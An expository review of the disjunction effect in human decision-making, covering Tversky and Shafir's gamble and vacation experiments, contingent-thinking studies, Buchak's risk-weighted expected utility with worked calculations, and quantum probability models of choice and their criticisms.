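In 1998 the psychologist Anthony Bastardi and Shafir took this further in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*. They argued that people who seek out such information then feel that they should use it, and so may make a choice that they would not have made if they had known the same fact from the start. In one scenario, students considered whether to take an interesting course. Most of those who learned at the outset that a less popular professor would teach it still chose to enrol. Others did not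 yet know whether the teacher would be this professor or an excellent one, and many of them preferred to wait. When they then learned that it would be the less popular professor, a good number decided against the course. The students who had waited for this fact gave it more weight than those who knew it from the start.

If this is right, reluctance to decide under uncertainty can do more harm than the loss of a small fee. The professor example is also stronger evidence of a mistake than the vacation problem. A student who pays $5 may want time to think, or may like to know what they are celebrating, but neither motive explains why the same fact about a professor should count for more because it arrived a day later.

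### Experiments on contingent thinking

Economists have studied a similar weakness in contingent thinking, which means working out what to do assuming that some event has happened. The problems they set usually have a correct answer, so mistakes are easier to identify than in the two-stage gamble.

One example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize lies behind one of three doors, and you choose a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and invites you to switch to the remaining one. Switching loses if your first choice was right and wins if it was wrong. Your first choice is wrong two times in three, so switching is better. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) cites an experiment by Friedman in which most people kept their original door.

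Another example is the problem of buying a company. Suppose a company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to you. You offer a price without knowing which it is, and the owner sells if your price is at least the company's value to them. An offer of 70 loses money, though it looks like a bargain because the company is worth 105 to you on average. The owner accepts 70 only if the company is worth 20 to them, so you get a company worth 30 to you and lose 40. An offer of 120 is always accepted and loses 15 on average. The best offer is 20, which is accepted half the time and then earns 10.

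In 2019 the economists Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa used this problem to test whether uncertainty itself makes the problem harder. Some participants faced one company of unknown value. Others made a single offer to two companies, knowing that one had the low value and the other the high value. With the figures above, an offer of 20 to both would buy the cheap company and earn 10, and an offer of 120 would buy both and lose 30. These results are twice the averages with one company, so the best offer is the same. Participants nevertheless did better with two companies, when both values were real rather than merely possible.

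That design comes close to the question raised by the two-stage gamble, because participants had to consider the same two cases in both versions and only the uncertainty changed. The result suggests that people find it hard to combine possibilities even when they can combine certainties. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* reports a similar pattern across several experiments, in which people come closer to the rational answer when they observe the relevant fact before acting than when the fact is hypothetical. In one of these, by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, traders drew information from a price that had occurred but not from a hypothetical one. The paper models this pattern by assuming that people work out the implications of what they know for only a limited number of steps.

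Vespa and Ignacio Esponda applied this idea to the sure-thing principle in a study with the Ellsberg urn. Compared with the usual wording, a wording that directed people to the cases in which their choice makes a difference brought their choices closer to the standard theory. The result concerns Savage's postulate P2, so it is not evidence of a disjunction effect, but it fits Tversky and Shafir's observation that people obey such principles when they can easily see how the principles apply.

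These experiments make it more credible that people often fail to think through possible outcomes, but they are still indirect evidence about the two-stage gamble. The company and Monty Hall problems are hard partly because people must infer something from an event, such as what an owner's acceptance implies about the company. In the two-stage gamble, the first toss gives no information about the next. Students only have to work out what they would want after a win and after a loss, and experimenters cannot mark their answers right or wrong.

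## The view that the answers need not be mistakes

Neither refusing the second gamble nor paying $5 to keep a holiday offer open is a mistake in itself. To call these answers mistakes, one must assume that participants who knew the result and those who did not saw themselves as facing the same choice, and that rational people obey the sure-thing principle. Some critics dispute the first assumption, arguing that the wording of the problems, or an ordinary wish to wait before spending money, gave participants good reason to answer differently when they did not know the result. Others accept that people break the principle but deny that this is irrational.

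### What the wording suggests

Bagassi and Macchi (2006), in *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty*, reworded the two problems and concluded that the effect does not depend on uncertainty. They argue that it appears because the text introduces goals irrelevant to the choice. Readers usually assume that a writer mentions something because it matters, so a problem that stresses what they don't know may lead them to conclude that finding out is part of the task.

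The 1992 wording gives this idea some support. Only students in the unknown condition read that they would learn the result of the first gamble after deciding about the second. They could take this to mean that the purpose of deciding was to learn the result, which they could do without risking more money by refusing the second gamble. In the vacation problem, as Shafir and colleagues show, the option of paying $5 had an extra clause for students whose result was pending, "after you find out whether or not you passed the exam". That clause gave them a reason to pay.

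The gamble that paid either $600 or $300 gives Tversky and Shafir's side a good reply. Participants in its unknown version were also told, in almost the same words, that they would not learn the result until they had decided, and 73 per cent accepted. Telling people this is therefore not enough to make them refuse. A defender of Bagassi and Macchi could answer that people are keener to learn whether they are ahead or behind than which of two prizes they have won. But that answer relies largely on the difference between winning and losing, as Tversky and Shafir's own explanation does.

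The effect also disappeared when participants read all three versions on one page. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to clearer thinking, but it fits the wording explanation too. People who see the versions side by side can tell that they differ only in what the participant knows, and can ignore the emphasis on not knowing.

Broekaert and colleagues warn that a person's mental picture of an unknown result may not match the formal "won or lost", so they described the first gamble in exactly those terms. They still found a disjunction effect among more risk-averse participants who answered the informed questions first, and a reverse effect among those who answered the unknown question first. Wording that simply pushed people towards refusing could not have produced both effects.

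Even if Bagassi and Macchi are right about the cause, their explanation justifies the students' answers better in the vacation problem than in the gamble. Students who thought the vacation problem was about waiting for the grade could choose to wait. In the gamble, students would learn the result whether they accepted or refused, so wanting to hear it was no reason to refuse.

### Reasons to wait for the exam result

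The most obvious defence of the students who paid to wait is that the $5 fee is small. Suppose a student is 95 per cent sure that she would go to Hawaii whether she passed or failed. A 5 per cent chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $5, so the fee is worth paying if buying a trip she turned out not to want would cost her more than $100. If it would cost her $400, a doubt of just over 1 per cent is enough to justify the fee.

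This reason still holds given the timing of the result, because a student who paid would know her grade before she had to buy. It also weakens the calculation that at least 28 per cent paid for information they did not need, because a student can predict that she would go whether she passed or failed and still not be certain.

Some people may also value knowing for its own sake, or dislike the thought of spending a holiday worrying about an exam, but neither motive explains paying the fee. The grade was due the day after the offer expired, whether or not a student paid, and she would know it long before she left for Hawaii. The fee only let her know the grade when she bought the holiday.

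A student might enjoy booking a trip more when she knows what it is for, and paying $5 for a more enjoyable purchase is not inconsistent. But a theorist who counts every such feeling as a consequence can justify any choice, and the sure-thing principle then rules nothing out.

A student might also want more time to think, whatever the grade. Tykocinski and Ruffle (2003), in *Reasonable reasons for waiting*, found that many people choose to wait even when waiting brings no new information, and that more people wait when they can wait longer. They concluded that describing such people as pursuing useless information may be an overstatement.

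Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007), in *Weighing waiting*, tested this by varying both the missing information and the cost of delay. In their first experiment, 160 students considered a course much like that in Bastardi and Shafir's scenario. Some read that the less popular professor would teach it, and others that they would find out the next day who would. The course had either six seats left, so that waiting was fairly safe, or only one. In a separate group of 46 students, 89 per cent had said they would enrol even with the less popular professor, so who taught the course should not have mattered to most people.

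In the second experiment, participants could buy a CD player at half price, for $120. Some knew they owed $90 for another repair, and others would find out the next day whether they did. The shop would hold the player overnight for $5 or $25. Each figure below is the share who chose to wait, out of about 40 people.

| Scenario | Cost of waiting | Bad news already known | News due tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
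| Course | Low (six seats left) | 32% | 48% |
| Course | High (one seat left) | 21% | 0% |
| CD player | Low ($5) | 43% | 35% |
| CD player | High ($25) | 27% | 3% |

When waiting cost little, many people waited although they had nothing to learn, and the differences between the known and unknown conditions were small enough to be due to chance. When waiting was costly, hardly anyone who lacked the information waited for it. People who already had the bad news were more likely to hesitate.

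Duncan and colleagues think that people wait because they lack confidence in a close decision. A student who knows that the less popular professor will teach the course finds it hard to decide whether to enroll. A student who does not know who will teach it can reason that she would certainly want the course with the more popular professor and might want it with the other, so enrolling is the better bet. She is reasoning sensibly about both outcomes, which Tversky and Shafir thought people avoided doing.

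Low confidence can explain why about 30 per cent of the 1992 students paid the fee even when they knew their grade, but not why twice as many paid when they did not yet know it. Duncan and colleagues do not claim that it explains the increase. They suggest that the vacation problem is less well defined than theirs, because students may not have settled what they want from a holiday. They also suggest that uncertainty may make it harder to picture the decision at all. They did not measure confidence directly.

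A further test would be to raise the fee for delaying the decision from $5 to $50. Far fewer students should pay if they saw the $5 as a cheap precaution, but the increase should matter less if they could not decide without a definite reason.

These reasons for waiting do not apply to the gamble, which offered no chance to wait. To defend the students who preferred to play after either result but refused when they did not know the result, a critic has to reject the sure-thing principle.

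### Allais's objection

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais attacked the theory that Savage's postulates support. Buchak presents his argument in *Risk and Tradeoffs* as two choices. The first is between a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people choose the chance of $5 million in the first case and the certain $1 million in the second.

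Savage's postulate P2 forbids this combination. To see why, suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides each prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| First choice, option B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, option C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, option D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

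A and B pay the same on the last 89 tickets, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities to the three prizes makes both A better than B and D better than C.

People who choose A and D can easily explain why. In the first choice they will probably win nothing whichever option they take, so they may as well try for more. In the second they can be sure of a million and do not want to give that up. The 89 tickets matter to them because those tickets determine whether the million is certain. Certainty is a feature of the whole gamble, and expected utility cannot take it into account because it scores each outcome separately and adds up the results.

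### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such choices. In her example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, while Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Both prefer $50 to a coin-flip between $100 and nothing. Expected utility theory can explain their preferences only by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

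The economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation can have implausible consequences. If someone turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth because extra money is worth less and less to them, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Yet people who refuse the first bet, as many do, would accept the second if the gain were large enough.

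Buchak concludes that rational people must settle how much they value each outcome, how likely it is, and how to weigh the security of a decent result against the chance of a very good one. Expected utility theory allows only one answer to the last question, which is to go by the average, but she thinks others can be rational too.

Her theory expresses that answer as a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. For a gamble with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where p is the probability of y, the value is

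u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

The person counts the worse outcome as guaranteed and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). With more outcomes, each further improvement has its own weight, based on the probability of doing at least that well. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, states that r must be continuous and strictly increasing, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. John Quiggin proposed the same mathematics in 1982 to describe how people choose, while Buchak offers it as an account of how they may rationally choose.

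The formula can produce Allais's choices. If r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the prize in millions, A is worth 0.022 and B 0.012, while C is worth 0.992 and D is worth 1. The person therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) replies that the standard theory can be made to accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way, which Buchak considers and rejects, is to redescribe the outcomes so that winning nothing after turning down a certain million differs from simply winning nothing. Rachael Briggs objects that followers of Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak holds that neither argument succeeds, though she grants that they show some drawbacks of her theory.

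Allais's choices violate P2, but they are not a disjunction effect, because nobody in his example learns anything about the ticket. The 1992 gamble can be used to check whether Buchak's theory also permits violations of the informal principle.

### The gamble in Buchak's formula

The following calculation is this report's, not Buchak's. It values each dollar equally, which is reasonable for sums of this size given Rabin's result. All amounts are measured relative to what the person had before the first gamble.

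After a win, refusing leaves the person $200 up. Accepting leaves them either $100 or $400 up, which is worth 100 + 300 × r(1/2). After a loss, refusing leaves them $100 down, and accepting is worth −200 + 300 × r(1/2). In both cases, accepting is better if r(1/2) is more than 1/3.

A person who does not know the result, and refuses, has even chances of being $200 up or $100 down, worth −100 + 300 × r(1/2). Accepting gives a quarter chance of $400, a half chance of $100 and a quarter chance of −$200. Its value is

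−200 + 300 × r(3/4) + 300 × r(1/4)

Accepting is therefore better if r(3/4) + r(1/4) − r(1/2) is more than 1/3.

Take the risk function r(p) = p², which gives an even chance of improvement a weight of only a quarter:

| First gamble | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | $200 | $175 | Refuse |
| Lost | −$100 | −$125 | Refuse |
| Unknown | −$25 | −$12.50 | Accept |

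This person violates the sure-thing principle, and Buchak's theory counts the choices as rational. But they are the reverse of the 1992 pattern.

The 1992 pattern requires r(1/2) to be more than 1/3 and r(3/4) + r(1/4) − r(1/2) to be less than 1/3. No risk function that curves upward throughout, as p² does, can meet both conditions. On such a curve, the rise from r(1/2) to r(3/4) is at least as large as the rise from r(1/4) to r(1/2), so r(3/4) + r(1/4) − r(1/2) is at least r(1/2). Anyone who accepts in the informed conditions therefore also accepts in the unknown one. A function that curves downward throughout fails as well, because r(3/4) + r(1/4) − r(1/2) is then at least 1/2.

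Less regular functions can produce this pattern. Suppose r(1/4) = 0.2, r(1/2) = 0.4 and r(3/4) = 0.5. After a win, accepting is worth $220 and refusing $200. After a loss, accepting is worth −$80 and refusing −$100. When the result is unknown, accepting is worth $10 and refusing $20. This person gives half the weight to the worst quarter of the possibilities and only a tenth to the quarter just above it. Someone might think that way, but it would be unexpected on most accounts of caution.

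The $600 or $300 gamble is a harder problem for this defence. It adds $400 to every final amount, and adding the same sum to every outcome does not change which option scores higher in Buchak's formula, as Easwaran notes for utilities. A person with this risk function should still accept the gamble in both informed conditions and refuse it in the unknown one. In the experiment, however, participants who did not know the result accepted about as often as the others. A risk function cannot explain both gambles if utility is linear in money. A defender could let utility change slope at the point where gains turn into losses, but that borrows the main idea of prospect theory, and the risk function would no longer be what explains the results.

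### Paying to know and paying not to know

Violating the principle can also be costly. Suppose the person above, whose choices match the 1992 pattern, is offered the chance to learn the result of the first gamble before deciding. If they foresee that they would accept after either result, hearing it amounts to accepting, which is worth $10 to them now. Refusing without hearing it is worth $20, so they would pay up to $10 not to hear.

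Suppose they pay $5 to refuse the second gamble and then learn the result of the first. Whatever the result, they now wish they had accepted, and would pay up to $20 to take the second gamble after all. If they pay $15 to do so, they end up with the same gamble they could have accepted at the start, but are $20 poorer.

A person who does not foresee their own choices makes a different mistake. To them, the best plan is to play only after a win, which is worth $40, so they would pay up to $20 to hear the result. But if they hear that they lost, they play anyway, because by then accepting is worth more than refusing, and so the information they paid for does not change what they do.

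This second case resembles that of a student in the vacation experiment who pays $5 to wait for her grade, expecting it to matter, but would buy the trip whether she passed or failed. If she could have foreseen this, paying is still a mistake under Buchak's theory, because its formula always ranks an option higher if it is better whatever happens.

Someone who accepts Buchak's theory can avoid these losses by binding themselves to a plan, for example by refusing in advance any offer to rejoin the gamble. But they know they will want to break the plan whichever way the coin landed. An expected-utility maximiser never has to pay to avoid hearing the result of the first gamble, because they can ignore it and choose as they would have without it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, also responds to critics who raise Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person accepts one at a time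 although together they guarantee a loss.

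## The view that no Bayesian model can produce the pattern

Buchak's theory departs from expected utility but keeps classical probability. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Emmanuel Pothos replace classical probability, which they consider too restrictive to describe how people think, with a different theory of probability. Their main argument is that no Bayesian model can produce the 1992 acceptance rates.

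### From the theorem to the data

The argument puts the two informed rates into the law of total probability. The first gamble had even odds, so each rate gets a weight of one half:

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64

No belief about the odds of having won makes the formula give the unknown rate of 0.36. The formula gives 0.59 if participants felt certain that they had lost, 0.69 if they felt certain that they had won, and a figure in between for any other belief. The observed rate is 23 percentage points below the lowest value the formula allows.

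The law of total probability is a theorem, but the argument needs the averaging assumption to connect the law to the data. The argument therefore rules out all Bayesian models that satisfy this assumption, but no others.

*A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) gives one reason to accept the assumption. In its "two-state" model, applied to the gamble, a participant who has not heard the result is thinking either "I won" or "I lost" when they decide, and then behaves like someone who has been told that result. The rate in the unknown condition then has to be a weighted average of the rates in the two informed conditions.

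People can also think "I don't know" without settling on either result. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore consider a third, "confused" state in which participants guess at random. Guessing would pull the unknown rate towards 50 per cent, which is below both informed rates, but could not pull it much lower. Only 35 of the 98 students accepted. If all 98 had tossed a coin, 35 or fewer would have accepted about one time in 300. This is good evidence against random guessing but not against every kind of confusion, because confused people who prefer to leave things as they are would refuse more than half the time.

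### An expected-utility chooser who makes errors

A second proof does not need the averaging assumption. Suppose a person calculates D, the advantage of accepting, as an expected-utility maximiser would, but does not always choose the better option. The chance of accepting is F(D), where F is any function that increases with D. A common choice is the logistic function, F(D) = 1/(1 + e^(−D)), which gives a 50 per cent chance of accepting when D is 0, 88 per cent when D is 2 and 12 per cent when D is −2.

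When the result is unknown, D is an average of the advantages after a win and after a loss, as in the proof of the sure-thing principle, so it lies between them. Because F increases with D, the chance of accepting when the result is unknown must lie between the chances of accepting after a known win and after a known loss. This holds for any probability p, any utility function and any increasing F.

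With the logistic function, an acceptance rate of 69 per cent after a win corresponds to an advantage of 0.80, and 59 per cent after a loss corresponds to 0.36. If a win and a loss are equally likely, the average advantage is 0.58, which gives a 64 per cent chance of accepting. An acceptance rate of 36 per cent would require an advantage of −0.58, but the average of two positive numbers cannot be negative.

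The chance of accepting when the result is unknown need not equal the average of the two informed chances, weighted by the same odds. If the advantage of accepting is 6 after a win and −2 after a loss, the informed chances are 99.8 and 12 per cent, which average 56 per cent. But the average advantage is 2, so the person accepts 88 per cent of the time without knowing the result. The proof shows only that this rate lies between the two informed rates.

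The proof assumes that a person values the outcomes in the same way, and is equally prone to error, in all three conditions. It covers only one person or a group of people who are all alike. A group of people with different tastes can show a disjunction effect even if none of them violates the sure-thing principle. The proof therefore rules out a single noisy chooser as the source of the pattern, but not every group of noisy choosers.

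### The Markov model of beliefs and actions

Perhaps people reach an unexpected answer because their beliefs and intentions change while they think. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, tested this idea with a Markov model, in which a person moves by chance between a fixed set of states and each move depends only on the current state. The model of the gamble has four states, each pairing a belief (win or loss) with an intention (play or refuse).

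The four states are like rooms. People who learn they won start in one of the two "win" rooms, and people who learn they lost start in one of the two "loss" rooms. They move between rooms as they deliberate, and the payoffs affect how likely they are to move towards playing. If 69 of every 100 people who start in the "win" rooms play, and 59 of every 100 who start in the "loss" rooms do, then 64 people will play in a group with 50 starting on each side.

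In mathematical terms, a table T(t) holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state in time t, and

final probabilities = T(t) × starting probabilities

The starting probabilities in the unknown condition are a mixture of those in the two informed conditions. Multiplying by T(t) preserves the mixture, so the final choice rate in the unknown condition is a weighted average of the rates in the two informed conditions, whatever the moving rates and however long people deliberate.

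Pothos and Busemeyer then added wishful thinking, which makes people who intend to play drift towards believing that they won, and people who intend to refuse drift towards believing that they lost. The Markov model still cannot produce the pattern, because this drift changes people's beliefs but does not directly move them between playing and refusing. At every moment, the overall pull towards playing is still a mixture of the pull on those who believe they won and the pull on those who believe they lost.

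The proof depends on the payoffs having the same influence on choice in all three conditions. Under Tversky and Shafir's explanation they do not, because people who don't know whether they are ahead or behind judge the second gamble from zero. A Markov model that gives the payoffs a different influence in the unknown condition could produce a rate of 36 per cent. *More Causes Less Effect*, a 2022 paper on interference in decisions, also suggests that a more elaborate classical equation might fit the observed choices.

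### Quantum probability without the physics

Quantum probability is a set of rules for calculating probabilities that physicists developed for experiments on particles. Psychologists can use these rules without claiming that the brain is a quantum device.

An arrow (a vector) of length 1 represents a state of mind. The horizontal direction stands for playing and the vertical direction for refusing. The arrow casts a shadow on each axis. The shadow's length, with a minus sign if it points left or down, is called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability of that choice. An arrow at 30 degrees to the horizontal has amplitudes of 0.87 for playing and 0.5 for refusing, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two probabilities always add up to 1.

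Amplitudes can be negative, although probabilities cannot. If an event can come about in two ways, classical probability adds the probabilities of the two ways. Quantum probability adds their amplitudes and then squares the total, provided that nothing has settled which way it came about. With amplitudes a and b,

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The last part, 2ab, is the interference term. If a is 0.6 and b is −0.5, the classical answer is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. The quantum answer adds the interference term, −0.6, which gives 0.01.

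Physicists call an undecided state of this kind a superposition. A person in a superposition is not in any one of the states until they answer, whereas in a Markov model a person who does not know the result is in one definite state at every moment, even if an observer cannot tell which. Busemeyer and colleagues compare a superposition to a juror who leans fully towards "guilty" and fully towards "not guilty" at once, rather than thinking the defendant moderately guilty.

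### The interference term in the gamble

Someone who does not know the result can come to play in two ways, through the thought of having won or the thought of having lost. At even odds, these have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 and 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.295. Quantum probability adds an interference term to the law of total probability, so the probability of playing, P(G), is

P(G) = 0.345 + 0.295 + interference term

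Since P(G) was 0.36, the interference term must be

0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

The amplitudes are the square roots of the two probabilities, 0.587 and 0.543. If each were simply a positive or negative number, the interference term could only be plus or minus 0.64. The unknown rate would then be either almost zero or an impossible 128 per cent. But when the state of mind has more than two dimensions, the part of it that favours playing is itself an arrow. The two ways of coming to play can therefore point in directions that are neither the same nor opposite, and the interference term depends on the angle Δ between them:

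interference term = 2 × 0.587 × 0.543 × cos Δ = 0.638 × cos Δ

An interference term of −0.28 requires cos Δ to be −0.44, so Δ is 116 degrees. Blutner and beim Graben make the same calculation for the vacation problem, where the buying rates were 54, 57 and 32 per cent. They assume that students thought passing and failing equally likely, and find an interference term of −0.23 and an angle of 114 degrees.

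The angle cannot take every value. The probabilities of playing and refusing must add up to 1, so an interference term of −0.28 for playing requires one of +0.28 for refusing. The two ways of arriving at a refusal have probabilities of 0.155 and 0.205, so their interference term cannot exceed 2 × √(0.155 × 0.205) = 0.36 in size. Given the two informed rates, quantum probability therefore allows an unknown rate anywhere from 28 to nearly 100 per cent, while the classical formula allows only 59 to 69 per cent. The observed rate falls within the quantum range, but that range is so wide that this alone is little evidence for the theory.

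### Why two dimensions are not enough

The simplest quantum model would put beliefs and actions on the same sheet of paper. Playing and refusing are one pair of perpendicular axes, and winning and losing are another pair, turned by an angle θ from the first. Learning of a win moves the arrow onto the "win" axis, where the probability of playing is cos² θ. Learning of a loss moves it onto the "loss" axis, where the probability of playing is sin² θ. These two probabilities always add up to 1.

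The two-dimensional model requires the rates of playing after a known win and after a known loss to add up to 100 per cent. In the 1992 data, they were 69 and 59 per cent, which add up to 128 per cent. Pothos and Busemeyer rejected this model for the same reason in the prisoner's dilemma, where the corresponding rates add up to even more.

Their own model has four dimensions, one for each combination of belief and action. This frees the two informed rates from having to add up to 1. Each arrow starts out equally inclined towards playing and refusing:

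| Belief and intention | After learning of a win | After learning of a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won, play | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Won, refuse | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lost, play | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Lost, refuse | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The entries are amplitudes, so the squares in each column add up to 1. The arrow for the unknown condition is the sum of the other two, each multiplied by 0.71. The model then represents the person's deliberation as a rotation of the arrow. The rotation follows Schrödinger's equation, the quantum counterpart of the equation that governs the Markov model.

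Two parameters control the rotation. The first, μ, represents how much better the gamble is than refusing, and turns the arrow towards playing. The second, γ, represents wishful thinking, and turns beliefs towards a win for someone inclined to play and towards a loss for someone inclined to refuse. Pothos and Busemeyer relate γ to cognitive dissonance, people's tendency to bring their beliefs into line with their actions. If γ is zero, the parts of the two informed arrows that favour playing stay at right angles, so the interference term is zero and the model gives the same weighted average as the classical one. If γ is not zero, beliefs and actions become linked, the two parts are no longer at right angles, and interference appears.

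With μ = 0.59 and γ = 1.74, the model gives acceptance rates of 68 per cent after a win, 58 per cent after a loss and 37 per cent in the unknown condition. The observed rates were 69, 59 and 36 per cent. The Markov model has the same two influences and the same number of parameters, but cannot closely match the observed rates.

These values are harder to accept as a description of how people think. By the model's formula, if μ were 0.59 and there were no wishful thinking, 94 per cent of people would play in every condition. In the model, wishful thinking therefore accounts for most of the refusals, even among participants who know the result. Someone who has just learned that they lost also has a 38 per cent chance of believing that they won. The experimenters did not ask participants what they believed, but it is unlikely that four in ten would be wrong about a result they had just read.

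The idea of wishful thinking also comes from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who intends to cooperate may hope that the other player will too. It is less obvious why someone who intends to bet again would become more confident of having won the previous bet.

Finally, the model needs an assumption about when the person stops deliberating. A rotation never settles, so the probability of playing rises and falls indefinitely, which *More Causes Less Effect* treats as a defect. Pothos and Busemeyer assume that people decide when the payoffs alone would first make playing most likely. When they let the decision time vary in the prisoner's dilemma, the model still produced a disjunction effect. They also point out that a decision ends the rotation. Even so, the Markov proof requires no assumption about stopping time, because it holds at every moment.

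### Order effects and other reasons for the quantum approach

The case for quantum probability also rests on results other than the gamble. Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, argue that a single set of rules can account for several puzzling results that psychologists had explained with separate rules of thumb. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman described as an outspoken campaigner is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Another is that answers tend to depend on the order of the questions, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013) regard as the feature that makes quantum theory attractive for describing judgements.

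In a Gallup poll, 50 per cent of respondents said Bill Clinton was honest when the question about him came first, and 57 per cent did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, the figures were 60 per cent when his question came first and 68 per cent when it came second. Quantum models treat the two questions as two pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Answering one question moves the arrow onto one of that question's axes, which changes the arrow's shadows on the other question's axes.

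Classical probability doesn't by itself predict an effect of question order, because "Clinton is honest and Gore is honest" has the same probability as "Gore is honest and Clinton is honest". But that rule applies to two facts in one distribution, and a classical model can treat being asked about Gore first as an event that changes what people think about Clinton. Pothos and Busemeyer object that such a model needs an extra parameter for question order, which the modeller has to add after seeing the data.

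Their best evidence is a prediction with no free parameters. Under the quantum rules, the combined share of people who answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both must be the same whichever question comes first, whatever the starting arrow and the angle between the axes. The size of each group can change with the order, but the changes must cancel out. Blutner and beim Graben report that Wang and Busemeyer's test of this prediction was surprisingly successful. The exception was one type of order effect, in which people may have received new information between the questions.

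This success supports quantum models of survey answers more than it supports the model of the gamble, which shares their general framework but has a different structure. In the survey model, the two questions are incompatible, meaning that a definite answer to one leaves the other unsettled. Pothos and Busemeyer rejected that structure for the gamble because the informed rates do not add up to 1. Their four-dimensional model treats belief and action as compatible, and its interference comes from the rotation during deliberation.

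Pothos and Busemeyer also see a likeness between interference and Tversky and Shafir's explanation, in which two good reasons for playing seem to cancel out. However, they write that knowing an uncertain matter has been settled, without learning how, can remove the interference. Students in the unknown condition knew that the coin had already landed, so to produce interference the model has to treat their beliefs as unsettled anyway. In both the gamble and the prisoner's dilemma, the participant's state of mind has to be settled for the interference to disappear, and it is not enough that the event is over. The theory does not specify in advance when knowing that an event is over will settle a person's mind.

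Broekaert and colleagues also found that a later quantum model described their 2020 results on the gamble better than a matched Markov model did.

### Whether quantum reasoning can be rational

If people follow the laws of quantum probability, their answers may be orderly rather than careless. Pothos and Busemeyer also argue that such reasoning can be rational. Classical probability requires one distribution over every combination of answers to every question a person might consider. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and nobody has the experience to give each one a sensible probability. Quantum probability does not require a joint distribution for incompatible questions, because it can represent them all in one small space, using different axes for each question. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that this may be the best practical scheme for a mind with limited resources.

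They also question the usual defences of classical probability. One is that its laws protect people from Dutch books, but they reply that this holds only if people value money in proportion to its amount, which most people do not. Another is that Bayesian learners eventually discover the truth, but this fails if the learners gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero at the start.

The psychologist Mike Oaksford objected that Pothos and Busemeyer had not explained what makes quantum reasoning rational. In *Quantum principles in psychology* (2013), their reply to commentators, they propose a minimal account in which a rational agent assesses uncertainty consistently, according to a set of formal principles. Quantum probability meets this standard as well as classical probability does.

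This defence is weak when applied to the students who refused the second gamble. The gamble has only four combinations of belief and action, and the quantum model represents all four, so limited mental resources are no reason to avoid a joint distribution. The 2009 paper also describes the pull of the payoffs as the "rational" component of the model and wishful thinking as an influence that can stop people from maximising expected utility. Since interference appears only when wishful thinking is present, the model's explanation of the disjunction effect depends on a component that the paper does not call rational. A consistent rule for handling uncertainty can still lead people to refuse a second bet that they would want after either result of the first.

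### The objection that the interference term is fitted

The most common criticism is that the interference term describes the disjunction effect without explaining it. The calculation above worked backwards from the unknown rate to the term, and then to the angle. Blutner and beim Graben, who favour the quantum approach, accept that researchers can fit its additional parameters to data without explaining the data. *Quantum Phase Stability in Human Cognition*, a 2019 paper by researchers who also use the approach, calls this the main hurdle to the approach's development, because the measured probabilities of decisions do not determine the angle, or phase.

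The first quantum model of the gamble, by Busemeyer and colleagues, reproduced the three rates of 69, 59 and 36 per cent exactly, but it had four adjustable parameters, more than the number of rates it had to fit. The 2009 model faces a stricter test because it fits three rates with two parameters and a fixed decision time. It could have failed to fit them, but the test is still weak because there is only one more rate than there are parameters.

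Pothos and Busemeyer reply that quantum models must obey strict rules, some of which do not apply to classical models. One of these rules excluded the two-dimensional version. They also cite a comparison by Busemeyer and Richard Shiffrin that penalised models for being flexible enough to fit too many possible results. It favoured a quantum model over a traditional one by a factor of about 2.1 or 2.5, depending on the starting assumptions. This is evidence against the charge that quantum models succeed only because they are flexible, but the factors are too small to show that the quantum model is right.

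Another answer is to predict the interference term before seeing the data. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2011) proves that the interference terms for all the options must add up to zero. It argues that people who dislike uncertainty will have a negative term for acting and a positive one for holding back, and reports that several experiments agree closely with sizes estimated in advance. The terms calculated above for the gamble and the vacation problem, −0.28 and −0.23, are also similar to each other. But Broekaert and colleagues found a reverse effect among participants who answered the unknown version first, which requires a positive term for playing. Aversion to uncertainty does not explain why the sign depends on the order of the questions.

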